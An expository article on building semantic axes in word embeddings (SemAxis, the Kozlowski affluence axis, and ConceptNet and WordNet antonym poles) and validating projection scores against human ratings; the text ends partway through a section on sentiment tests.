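# Measuring many dimensions of cultural meaning in word embeddings

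## Word vectors, rating scales and what counts as a good measure

A word embedding is a set of vectors, one per word, that a computer learns from the contexts in which the words occur. Each vector is a list of numbers, commonly 300, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Engineers wanted embeddings for web search, translation and other language software, but from about 2016 researchers also began to use them to measure cultural meaning. They take two opposed ideas, such as poor and rich, find the direction in the vector space that leads from one to the other, and calculate how far along it other words lie. That direction is a semantic axis, the words that fix its two ends are its pole words, and a word's position along it is its projection score. If the method works, a scholar can find out without a survey whether the writers of a century of books treated opera as richer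 than jazz.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured the connotations of words by having people rate them. Researchers now use those ratings, and psychologists' standards for judging a measure, to evaluate the newer method of using word vectors.

### From text to vectors

Most of the early studies used either the word2vec or the GloVe algorithm. Word2vec came from Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its best-known variant, the skip-gram model. The model goes through a text and, at each word, predicts the words within a few places on either side. Every word has two vectors, one used when it is the prompt for a prediction and one used when it is a neighbour being predicted. The model multiplies the prompt's vector and the neighbour's vector entry by entry and adds up the results to get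 their dot product. The higher the dot product, the higher the probability the model assigns to that neighbour.

An exact probability would need a sum over the whole vocabulary for every prediction, so Mikolov and colleagues used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each pair of words that occur together, the program draws other words at random, 5 to 20 for a small body of text and 2 to 5 for a large one. It then nudges the vectors to raise the dot product for the real pair and lower it for the pairs with random words, without using any word definitions.

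GloVe starts from counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulate how often each word occurs near each other word, and they argue that the useful information lies in ratios. In a corpus (a body of text) of six billion words they compared the company of "ice" with the company of "steam":

| Context word | Probability near "ice" divided by probability near "steam" | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
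|---|---|---|
| solid | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| gas | 0.085 | −2.5 |
| water | 1.36 | 0.3 |
| fashion | 0.96 | −0.04 |

"Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, so both ratios sit near one. Only the words that bear on the difference between ice and steam stand out. GloVe therefore fits the vectors so that, for a word $i$ and a context word $k$,

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k \approx \log X_{ik},$$

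where $X_{ik}$ is the number of times $k$ occurs near $i$, $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the word and context vectors, and the constants $b$ soak up how common each word is. Write this equation once for "ice" and once for "steam", subtract, and the difference of the two word vectors, multiplied by the vector for "solid", comes out at roughly 2.2, the logarithm in the table.

With either algorithm, two words can have similar vectors without ever occurring together. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which get similar vectors if both appear near "work" and "office", even if no sentence contains both.

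The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths $\|u\|$ and $\|v\|$ makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. With two numbers per word, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. A cosine of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions, which is not the same as two words having opposite meanings. "Woman" and "man" are opposites in a sense, but they occur in much the same sentences and their vectors are close together.

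Word2vec and GloVe produce static vectors, which means a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "man" has one vector for the noun, the exclamation "oh man" and the verb in "man the station". Later language models such as BERT compute contextual vectors, which change with the surrounding text, so "dog" can have different vectors in a sentence about pets and in an insult.

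### Why a difference can act as a direction

Word2vec first drew wide attention for its vector arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain", added "France", and found that the result was closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Similarly, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" seems to match the difference between "queen" and "king", and adding it to another word's vector moves that vector in a fixed direction.

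Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" works because the two words have so much in common. Both refer to adult humans, and both can be the subject of nearly any verb. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* that the subtraction removes the shared humanness and leaves the difference in gender. In GloVe, multiplying this difference by the vector for any context word gives approximately the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of finding that context word near "woman" divided by the probability of finding it near "man". A projection score goes beyond this ratio because it compares the difference with the whole vector for a word such as "nurse", which reflects every context in which "nurse" occurs, including the many where neither "woman" nor "man" is nearby.

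In practice, the differences between paired word vectors are not quite parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "grandmother" minus "grandfather" differs from "gal" minus "guy", partly because "grandfather" is also a legal verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, and partly because word counts from any finite text are noisy. But when they compared ten such gender pairs, a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences, so researchers usually combine several pairs into one axis.

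### Gender, race and the step beyond bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings before they spread to search engines and hiring software, so they first had to show that the stereotypes were there. They took vectors trained on Google News articles and projected the names of occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

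Simple counting would have done worse than word vectors. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in print than "female nurse" because writers mention what they find surprising and leave out what they expect. Judging by counts, nursing would look like a male occupation, but the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared word vectors with results from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that infers people's associations from how fast they respond to paired words or pictures. They built a counterpart for text, the Word Embedding Association Test, and used it to reproduce a range of the human results with GloVe vectors trained on web text. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects. Others concerned race, or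 tied women's names to family and men's to careers.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tracked change over time in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, using a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century and comparing the results with US census data. As women entered more occupations, the occupation words moved closer to the female words. For ethnicity, they used surnames and found that "professor" and "physicist" lay close to Asian surnames, and "housekeeper" and "janitor" to Hispanic ones. They also tested whether the gender scores in present-day news text follow actual employment or people's stereotypes about it. Women's actual share of each occupation accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores, and crowd workers' stereotype ratings accounted for 66%. When both were included in one statistical model, the ratings still predicted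 the scores, but the employment figures added nothing detectable.

All three teams were looking for bias, and Kozlowski and colleagues objected to that framing more than to the methods. In an embedding, "scientist" leans masculine and "opera" leans rich, and a student of culture wants to know both, whether or not either is unfair. On this view, removing stereotypes from an embedding discards evidence. People also classify things by far more than gender and race, for example as fair or unfair, beautiful or ugly, and new or old. Social class alone combines money, education, prestige and taste, and a single axis cannot show how these relate.

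Researchers also had a practical reason to use embeddings. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, observe that English has tens of thousands of words for kinds of people, that beliefs about each vary along many dimensions, and that survey data from the past are extremely sparse. No survey could cover every word on every dimension. With an embedding, researchers can score every word in its vocabulary on any dimension they define.

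### Osgood's rating scales

Researchers scored words between opposites before word vectors existed. In 1957 the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential, a survey method in which people rate words on scales between two opposites. Kozlowski and colleagues quote a typical question about whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or "rough". Neither word literally describes a dictator's texture, so respondents can only answer from the connotations of "dictator".

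Osgood's team collected ratings on many such scales and looked for patterns behind them. Three broad factors kept recurring, for words and also for paintings, sculptures and sonar signals: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (passive to active). Researchers still ask people to rate these factors directly. Joseph and Morgan gave their respondents sliders from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", from "powerless, little" to "powerful, big", and from "slow, quiet, inactive" to "fast, noisy, active". On average, respondents rated children as good and weak, and thugs as bad and powerful.

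Osgood's own results count against the idea that connotation has only three dimensions and that further axes are superfluous. When his team chose scales with unrelated meanings, the three factors captured a fairly small part of the variation. By 1969, as Kozlowski and colleagues report, he had concluded that the semantic differential captures mainly the affective side of meaning, how people feel about a thing, and systematically misses the more denotative side, what the thing is. Kozlowski and colleagues add that embeddings need more than 200 dimensions to recover complex relations among words. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the coordinates of an embedding are an engineering choice and nobody has shown that each one matches a distinction people draw. Osgood's conclusion also means that when ratings like his are the standard, an axis can agree with them well by tracking good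 and bad feeling, without measuring the property it is named for.

### Reliability, validity and correlation

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when incidental things change. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight three times in a row, even if that weight is two kilos too high. For embeddings, the incidental things include the random numbers that start the training, the exact selection of documents and the choice of pole words. Durrheim and colleagues cite a study in which Alina Arseniev-Koehler and Jacob Foster trained a model 25 times and found that "boyish" came out masculine every time, but always less so than "tough guy". This suggests that the result is stable across training runs, though it could still change with other pole words.

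Convergent validity is agreement between two measures of the same thing. If a fitness watch reports 2,000 steps and a friend who counted them got 1,980, the close match supports the watch's count. Projection scores are usually compared with people's ratings of the same words.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure captures its own concept and not just a related one. A mathematics test made up of long word problems may agree well with other mathematics tests and still mostly sort pupils by reading ability. In word embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the direction between "softball" and "football", and "receptionist" fell on the softball side. They calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but about none of it for "pitcher", which has a real connection with softball. A measure of taste in sports based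 on this direction would therefore also capture a good deal of gender.

The standard gauge of convergent validity in this field is Pearson's correlation, $r$. Given scores $x$ and ratings $y$ for the same words, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is the cosine between the two lists after subtracting each list's average. It runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. It does not depend on units, so it can be used to compare cosines that differ by hundredths with ratings from 0 to 100.

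The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for. With $r = 0.6$, the share is 36%. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, someone who guessed the average for every word would typically miss by about 20 points, and using the scores would reduce that to about 16. Scores with this much error can tell us something about a large group of words, but they are a weak guide to the rating of any one word. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise in the ratings, so a low $r$ does not by itself show that the embedding is at fault.

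Published figures are also hard to compare because some papers report $r$ and others $r^2$. The 66% that Garg and colleagues found corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.81. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had supplied the stereotype ratings, reported 0.51 for vectors from the same news text. Garg and colleagues kept only the occupations with census data, used a list of words for each gender instead of one pair, and compared distances instead of projecting. Any of these choices could change the correlation.

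### Associations in text and beliefs in a population

A projection score might measure the associations in a particular body of text or the beliefs of a population. Durrheim and colleagues lean towards the first view. They describe embeddings as a record of the language environment in which people think and act, and they stress that individuals repeat some of its biases and reject others. Joseph and Morgan aim to measure a society's beliefs, and they assume, with acknowledged exceptions, that their survey respondents represent American culture at large.

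The two readings need different evidence. If a score describes a newspaper archive, it must be reliable and its axis must measure what it is labelled as measuring, but no survey of the public could refute it. Even then, the score can be hard to interpret. Durrheim and colleagues ask whether "first lady" might score as masculine only because it often appears near "president". That association is really in the text, but it has little to do with how people think of first ladies.

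If the same score is meant to measure what people believe, it also has to agree with ratings from people of the place and time being studied. In recent American news, scores for gender and occupations follow stereotypes more closely than they follow employment figures, which supports reading them as measures of belief. Far fewer ratings are available for earlier periods. Kozlowski and colleagues found one usable set from the 1950s, in which 30 college students had rated 360 common words on 20 scales.

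## How an axis is built from opposites

To build a semantic axis, a researcher chooses words for each of its two ends and combines their vectors into one direction. The common ways of combining them take a line of arithmetic and give almost the same result. Choosing the words is harder because English has no official list of opposites. Researchers take their words from reference works that lexicographers and engineers made for other purposes.

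### Averaging and subtracting

A single pair of words can define a rough axis. Using vectors trained on Google News, Kozlowski and colleagues added "affluence" to "hockey", subtracted "poverty", and got a vector close to "lacrosse". Averaging several pairs gives a cleaner axis because it reduces the effect of anything peculiar to one pair.

The difference for pair $i$ is $g + e_i$, where $g is the contrast that all the pairs share and $e_i$ is the part specific to that pair. The average over $n$ pairs is $g$ plus the average of the $e_i$. If the $e_i$ point in unrelated directions and are about equally long, their average is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as a single one, so with sixteen pairs it is about a quarter as long. Averaging cannot remove a contrast that all the pairs share, even one the researcher did not want, because it is part of $g$.

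An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, average first and subtract afterwards. Their method, also called SemAxis, is meant for comparing how different communities use words. Take $n$ vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the words at one pole and $m$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the words at the other. The axis runs from the mean of the $b$ words to the mean of the $a$ words:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j.$$

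The projection score of a word with vector $w$ is its cosine with the axis:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{w \cdot V}{\|w\|\,\|V\|}.$$

A word with a positive score leans towards the $a$ pole, and a word with a negative score leans towards the $b$ pole. Swapping the poles only reverses the signs of the scores.

Kozlowski and colleagues subtract first and average afterwards. They arrange the pole words in pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and take the mean of the differences:

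$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i).$$

Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, call this the "paired" method and call averaging first the "pooled" method. If both poles have $n$ words and each word counts once, the two methods give exactly the same axis, because a sum of differences equals a difference of sums:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i.$$

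The right-hand side contains no pairs. Nobody has to decide, then, whether the proper opposite of "rich" is "poor" or "impoverished".

An example with invented vectors, using two numbers per word instead of 300, shows this. Let "rich" be (1, 0.2), "affluent" (0.8, 0.6), "poor" (−0.6, 0.2) and "impoverished" (−0.8, 0.4). The mean of the two rich words is (0.9, 0.4) and the mean of the two poor words is (−0.7, 0.3). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the pooled axis, (1.6, 0.1). Pairing "rich" with "poor" and "affluent" with "impoverished" gives the differences (1.6, 0) and (1.6, 0.2), which average to (1.6, 0.1). Swapping the partners gives (1.8, −0.2) and (1.4, 0.4), which also average to (1.6, 0.1).

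Now let "golf" be (0.6, 0.8) and "boxing" (−0.28, 0.96). Both vectors have length 1, and the axis has length $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.603$, so

$$\text{score(golf)} = \frac{0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1}{1.603} \approx 0.65,$$

$$\text{score(boxing)} = \frac{-0.28 \times 1.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1}{1.603} \approx -0.22.$$

The two sports are fairly similar overall, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, but they fall on opposite sides of the axis. The axis runs almost entirely along the first number, so the large second number that the sports share has little effect on their scores. With real vectors, Kozlowski and colleagues likewise found "golf" and "tennis" on the rich side and "boxing" and "camping" on the poor side.

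### When the pairing matters

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether it matters which opposites are paired. They randomly shuffled their 42 pairs for affluence, so that "rich" might be paired with "impoverished" instead of "poor". On average, the shuffled axes agreed with survey ratings of class only marginally less well than the original. They also tried the pooled method, which they described as mathematically distinct from their own, and got very similar results. But by the formula printed in their article, shuffling should not change the axis at all as long as every word has a vector.

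The released code, *Geometry of Culture*, includes a step that the printed formula lacks. After scaling every word vector to length 1 and subtracting the vectors in each pair, the code also scales each difference to length 1 before averaging. This makes the axis depend on how the words are paired, because each difference is divided by its own length, which depends on the two words in it. For two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $c$, the difference has length $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a difference of length 0.77, and a pair with a cosine of 0.1 has one of length 1.34. Without the extra scaling, the pair with the lower cosine would count 1.7 times as much in the average.

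There is a case for the scaling. Two opposites with a low cosine occur in rather different surroundings, so their difference probably contains a good deal besides the intended contrast, and equal weights keep such a pair from dominating. In the invented example the effect is slight:

| How the axis is built | Golf | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, or paired in either way, without scaling the differences | 0.65 | −0.22 |
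| Differences scaled, rich–poor and affluent–impoverished | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| Differences scaled, rich–impoverished and affluent–poor | 0.66 | −0.20 |

The identity also fails when words repeat. In the affluence list in *Geometry of Culture*, "cheap" is paired with "invaluable", "luxury" and "precious", so it counts three times, while "poor" counts once. The 42 pairs contain only 38 different rich words and 37 different poor ones. Pooling the words and counting each once would give a slightly different axis. Missing words have a similar effect. If one word in a pair has no vector, the paired method drops both words, but the pooled method can keep the other one because it doesn't need poles of equal size.

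Bolukbasi and colleagues used a third method, principal component analysis, to find the main direction in their ten gender pairs. Stoltz and colleagues expect all three methods to give similar results, but they point out that this one can also be used to measure how much of the variation among the pair differences the best direction leaves unexplained. If it leaves much unexplained, the pairs do not share a single contrast, which a plain average would hide.

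Some older work scores a word without building an axis vector, by measuring the word's similarity to each pole and subtracting one result from the other. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, trace this practice to Turney and Littman in 2003. If all word vectors have length 1, this method ranks words in the same order as SemAxis. A word's average cosine with the $a$ words minus its average cosine with the $b$ words then equals $w \cdot V$, which is the projection score multiplied by the length of the axis, and that length is the same for every word.

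All of these formulas require vectors for the pole words and the scored words in the same space. For their history of class, Kozlowski and colleagues train a separate embedding for each decade and build a new axis in each. An and colleagues study online communities that have too little text to train good vectors from scratch, so they take an embedding trained on a large background corpus and continue training it on the community's text. This further training must be long enough for the vectors to reflect the community's usage, but not so long that they lose the broad relations among words that an axis depends on. To judge when to stop, An and colleagues check that the scores on an axis have settled and that the embedding's accuracy on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions has not fallen far.

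### Why a score of zero is not neutral

A projection score of zero means only that $w \cdot V = 0$, so the word's dot product with the average rich vector equals its dot product with the average poor vector. It doesn't establish that the word is neutral between rich and poor, because which words score zero depends on the choice of pole words. In the invented example, replacing "impoverished" with a word "penniless" at (−0.8, −0.4) changes the axis to (1.6, 0.5), which raises "golf" from 0.65 to 0.81 and "boxing" from −0.22 to 0.02. "Boxing" is now on the rich side even though its vector hasn't changed, but it still scores far below "golf".

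Both scores rose because both sports have a large second number, and the new axis gives that number more weight. In a real embedding, words from one domain also share a lot, so if the pole words happen to lean towards or away from that domain, the scores of all its words shift together. Suppose two words have vectors of equal length, $s + u_1$ and $s + u_2$, where $s$ is the part they share. The difference between their dot products with the axis is $(u_1 - u_2) \cdot V$, which doesn't depend on $s$. Comparing golf with boxing is therefore safer than reading either score alone, for the same reason that subtracting "man" from "woman" isolates gender: the subtraction removes what the two words share.

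In *Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues found that "baseball" and "basketball" both scored close to zero on the affluence axis, which they read as a sign of no strong class association. Their survey used a scale from 0 (very working class) to 100 (very upper class). Baseball's rating of 47 fits that reading, but basketball was rated 37, the same as boxing. A reader who took zero as neutral would miss that respondents saw basketball as clearly more working class than the midpoint. The usual check on an axis, a Pearson correlation with survey ratings, would not reveal the problem, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

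The size of a score is also hard to interpret. In 300 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so a word's cosine with an axis tends to be small. The released code's plot of ten sports covers only scores from −0.25 to 0.25. A score of 0.15 may therefore be high for one axis and ordinary for another. To compare across axes, a researcher can measure how many standard deviations a word's score is from the average for other words on the same axis.

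Even a large score may reflect only that words often appear together, as "first lady" and "president" do. Lucy and colleagues found health occupations close to words for "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people.

### Antonyms from ConceptNet

An and colleagues wanted a large stock of ready-made axes that went beyond good and bad, so they used ConceptNet, a free database of statements about words. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe the version that SemAxis uses in *ConceptNet 5.5*. It holds over 21 million statements, such as "a net is used for catching fish", each linking two words or phrases by a labelled relation. ConceptNet grew out of a crowd-sourced collection of common-sense knowledge, but by version 5.5 most of its statements, 18.1 million, came from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary. One of ConceptNet's 36 core relations is "Antonym".

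SemAxis reduces these antonyms to a list of axes in several steps:

1. Extract every pair of terms that ConceptNet links as antonyms, and discard terms that are not English or have more than one word.
2. Remove duplicates that differ only by a synonym. ConceptNet has both "empower" and "prohibit" and "empower" and "forbid", and because it lists "prohibit" and "forbid" as synonyms, only one of the pairs stays.
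3. Ask crowd workers whether the two words have opposite meanings, and keep the pairs for which a majority agrees.
4. Remove near-duplicates that the synonym lists missed. "Advisedly" and "accidentally" form almost the same contrast as "purposely" and "accidentally", and the two had a cosine of 0.51. An and colleagues set the limit at 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, and they note that other purposes may call for another limit.
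5. Drop words that have no vector in the Google News embedding.

The result was 732 pairs. Some are plainly social, such as "respectful" and "disrespectful", while in others, such as "exogenous" and "endogenous", neither word is positive or negative.

The crowd workers rejected erroneous pairs such as "5" and "3", and "have" and "has". Such pairs can get in partly because ConceptNet defines antonyms loosely. According to *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020), the relation covers both the two ends of a scale and things that are basically similar but differ in one key respect. This looseness is useful for measuring social meaning, because many social categories are of the second kind. A boy and a girl, for example, are alike in most ways but differ in one that people care about.

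ConceptNet also stores words mostly by spelling, without separating their senses, so "lead" has one entry for both the metal and the act of leading. Speer and colleagues count this as a strength because word embeddings treat ambiguity the same way. But it is a risk when building an axis, because two words are usually opposites in only one sense, while a static vector mixes all the senses that occur in the text. For example, the 732 pairs include "loose" and "monogamous", which are opposites only when "loose" refers to sexual behaviour. In most texts, "loose" more often describes clothing, screws or change.

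After choosing the pairs, An and colleagues replace each pole word's vector with the average of that vector and those of its nearest neighbours, ten in their test. This made the scores depend less on the starting pair. The method needs no thesaurus, and it adapts to the corpus, since a word's neighbours in a gaming forum may differ from its neighbours in the news.

Lucy and colleagues object that the neighbours averaged into a pole may reflect the wrong sense of a word. One SemAxis pair is "green" and "experienced", where "green" means new to a job. The nearest neighbours of "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced", so the averaging strengthens the unwanted sense and makes the pole largely about colour. They also warn that a word's neighbours may include its antonym. If "bad" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", and "good" is among those of "bad", then both words appear once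 in each pole and the subtraction cancels them, leaving an axis built only from their other neighbours.

Joseph and Morgan say the 732 axes come from WordNet, but the SemAxis paper gives the source as ConceptNet 5.5, a different database. Some of the pairs may still go back to WordNet, which is one of ConceptNet's sources. But the two databases differ in what counts as an antonym and in who decided it, so a researcher who tried to rebuild the SemAxis list from WordNet would get different axes.

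### Pairs from old and new thesauri

Kozlowski and colleagues started with contrasts drawn from sociological theory, such as affluence, education, cultivation and status, and searched five thesauri for words to represent each one. Three of the thesauri are from the late twentieth century, and the other two date from 1903 and 1912, because their corpus runs from 1900 to 1999 and the vocabulary of class changed in that time. "Luxuriant" and "penurious" occur only in the early decades, and "privileged" and "underprivileged" only in the late ones.

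For each decade, the researchers use only the pairs that occur in the text, so that the axis follows changes in the language. But this means the axis itself can change between decades. If a word's affluence score rises between 1910 and 1980, its associations may have changed, or the set of pole words may have. Using only pairs that occur in every decade would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude the words most distinctive of each period's writing.

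Kozlowski and colleagues say that selecting pairs from the thesaurus took some discretion, because its entries include many loose synonyms unsuited to the purpose. Their published affluence list has words for people ("wealthy", "penniless"), goods ("luxurious", "threadbare"), solvent and insolvent debtors, and developed and underdeveloped places. This breadth is useful because the axis has to place occupations, sports and foods alike. But the list also includes "valuable" and "valueless", "priceless" and "worthless", and "exquisite" and "ruined", which contrast good with bad at least as much as rich with poor. The morality list contains "good" and "bad" themselves. The choice of words therefore creates some overlap between these axes and a general scale of good and bad.

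In the education list, by contrast, eight of the nine pairs consist of a word and the same word with a negative prefix, such as "educated" and "uneducated", "schooled" and "unschooled", or "literate" and "illiterate". These pairs are clear opposites in meaning, but the prefixed words may also share other traits, such as being rarer and more formal than the words they negate. Averaging the pairs will barely reduce a difference that eight of them share.

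Thesauri have an advantage over a list of adjectives because they also cover nouns. For the axis of employment, Kozlowski and colleagues use "employer" and "employee", "owner" and "worker", and "capitalist" and "proletarian". No pair of adjectives expresses these social positions as directly.

Race has no clear opposites. The race list in *Geometry of Culture* has only seven pairs, among them "African" and "European" and "Afro" and "Anglo". These pairs name groups that Kozlowski and colleagues chose to contrast, and the researchers acknowledge that other contrasts, such as Hispanic and white, would be just as meaningful. Four of the seven pairs are forms of "black" and "white", with and without capitals and in the singular and plural. When the researchers converted their book corpus to lower case, the capitalised forms disappeared and five pairs remained. The lower-case words "black" and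 "white" also refer to paint, cloth and chess pieces, which the researchers give as one reason for leaving race out of their historical analysis.

Where the dictionary has no opposites, personal names can also mark the poles. Joseph and Morgan mention several studies that used names typical of one gender or racial group. A name like "Amy" has no second meaning as a colour to interfere, although it may bring in the class and age of the people who have it. Joseph and Morgan also cite findings that pole words should be frequent, which counts against some of the thesaurus words. "Necessitous" and "impecunious" are precise terms for being poor, but both are too rare in most modern texts to get a dependable vector.

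### Word sets from WordNet

WordNet is a dictionary arranged by meaning. Work on it began in 1985 at Princeton University under the psychologist George Miller, according to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021). It groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, and records relations between them, including antonymy between adjectives. Because a word with several senses belongs to several sets, WordNet ties an antonym to a particular sense, which ConceptNet mostly does not do.

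The simplest way to build axes is to use pairs of opposites as they are. *FrameAxis* (2020), a later method that adopts the SemAxis definition of an axis, starts from 1,828 pairs of opposite adjectives in WordNet. It removes 207 that have no GloVe vectors and uses each of the other 1,621 as an axis with one word at each end. This gives more than twice as many axes as SemAxis has, but without averaging over several words, the oddities of a single word can distort an axis.

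Lucy and colleagues build larger poles. For each end of an axis, they collect an adjective's synonyms and the adjectives of related meaning that WordNet links to it as "similar to". They leave out acronyms, which are often ambiguous, and keep an axis only if each end has at least three adjectives with a GloVe vector. This gives 723 axes (SemAxis has 732), with an average of 9.6 adjectives at each end. Like An and colleagues, they subtract the mean of one pole from the mean of the other, partly because they then don't have to pair the adjectives. The poles no longer depend on the neighbours of "green" in the embedding, because a lexicographer has already decided which adjectives go with which sense.

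The vectors still mix the senses of a word. One of the poles that Lucy and colleagues list contains "boneless", "deboned" and "boned". WordNet's grouping is correct, since a boned chicken has had its bones taken out, but a reader might reasonably place "boned" at the other end of the axis, and its vector will reflect every use of the word in the corpus. To address this, they use contextual vectors drawn from suitable sentences.

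They also devised a check on the word sets that needs no human ratings. They remove one adjective, build the axis from the others, and see whether the removed adjective scores on its own side. With GloVe vectors, 503 of the 723 axes passed at both ends, and the worst failures included "east" and "west" and "right" and "left". The check can show that the words in a set are consistent with each other, but not that they represent the idea in the label, because a set that consistently tracked formality or word frequency would also pass.

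WordNet covers many contrasts, but its makers did not select them for their importance in social life. It includes opposites for "boneless" as well as for "honest", and either pair could define an axis. Early in their project, Kozlowski and colleagues tried to choose axes from the data alone. They collected every antonym pair in WordNet, calculated how much of the variance in the whole embedding each one explained, and found that "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal" explained the most. They concluded that researchers should use theory to choose which axes to study, since a contrast can separate many words in the vector space without mattering much in how people treat one another.

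### Contrasts that general reference works lack

*Adaptive Axes* (Zeng, Jin and Voigt, 2024) criticises ConceptNet and WordNet because both are fixed, general-purpose resources, while stereotypes are often specific to a domain. People may hold one stereotype of a group in science and another in sport or music. Similarly, a researcher who studies news about trade may need an axis from globalisation to nationalism. No dictionary lists those two words as antonyms, but people often use them as opposites in political argument.

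They also find the WordNet poles too broad. One pole in the set that Lucy and colleagues built includes "animal", "bodily", "carnal", "material", "personal" and "somatic", and the opposite pole includes "intellectual", "moral", "psychogenic" and "rational". Each word's inclusion can be defended, but it is hard to say in a phrase what the axis measures. A high score might reflect sensuality, physical illness or ownership of goods.

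Zeng and colleagues tried several ways of trimming such poles. Keeping the subset of words that put the greatest distance between the two poles worked best. With a recent text embedding model, this raised the number of axes that passed the leave-one-out check from 603 to 641 of the same 723. Some of this gain follows from the method itself, because removing the words nearest the opposite pole makes it easier for the remaining ones to fall on their own side. When they asked a large language model to trim the poles by meaning, the number fell to 537, so words that fit together in meaning evidently do not always have vectors that point the same way.

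For contrasts that WordNet lacks, they had GPT-4 write 13 new axes for politics, trade, and culture and education. These axes use phrases, such as "peaceful protests" versus "military intervention", so they require a model that can turn a whole phrase into a vector. The method is quick and can supply axes for any subject, but it leaves the choice of opposites to a language model, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues based theirs on sociological theory. The opposite of nationalism might be globalisation, regionalism or indifference to politics, and each choice would sort countries differently.

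To show that the new axes are meaningful, Zeng and colleagues calculate how widely passages from each domain spread along them, and find more spread than on most general axes. This shows that the axes separate the texts, but it is weak evidence that they measure what they are named for, since "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal" ranked top among the WordNet pairs on a similar criterion.

Some social categories can't be captured by a list of opposites. Stoltz and colleagues use religion as an example. A researcher can subtract the average of the Muslim, Jewish, Jain and other vectors from the Christian one, but the far end of that axis is a mixture of faiths with little in common except not being Christian. Stoltz and colleagues suggest building one such axis for each religion, or estimating a word's similarity to each religion while holding the others constant. Both methods produce a set of scores,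 which is harder to read than a position on a single line between two opposites.

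## Tests against ratings of objects and ordinary words

Subtracting one set of word vectors from another always produces a direction, whether or not it measures what the researcher intended. To check, researchers compare words' scores along that direction with people's ratings of the same words. These tests have covered sentiment, social class, gender, race and physical properties such as size, and the agreement ranges from almost perfect to none.

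### Sorting good words from bad

An and colleagues tested SemAxis on the contrast between good and bad, using a benchmark that William Hamilton and colleagues had published in 2016. The positive pole had ten words such as "good", "lovely" and "excellent", and the negative pole had ten such as "bad", "horrible" and "poor". An and colleagues used vectors trained on Google News to score words from the General Inquirer, a 1960s dictionary that labels words as positive or negative. They repeated the test on Twitter vocabulary with a separate embedding and pole words such as "awesome" and "nasty".

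Their first statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. SemAxis reached 92.2% on standard English and 90.0% on Twitter.

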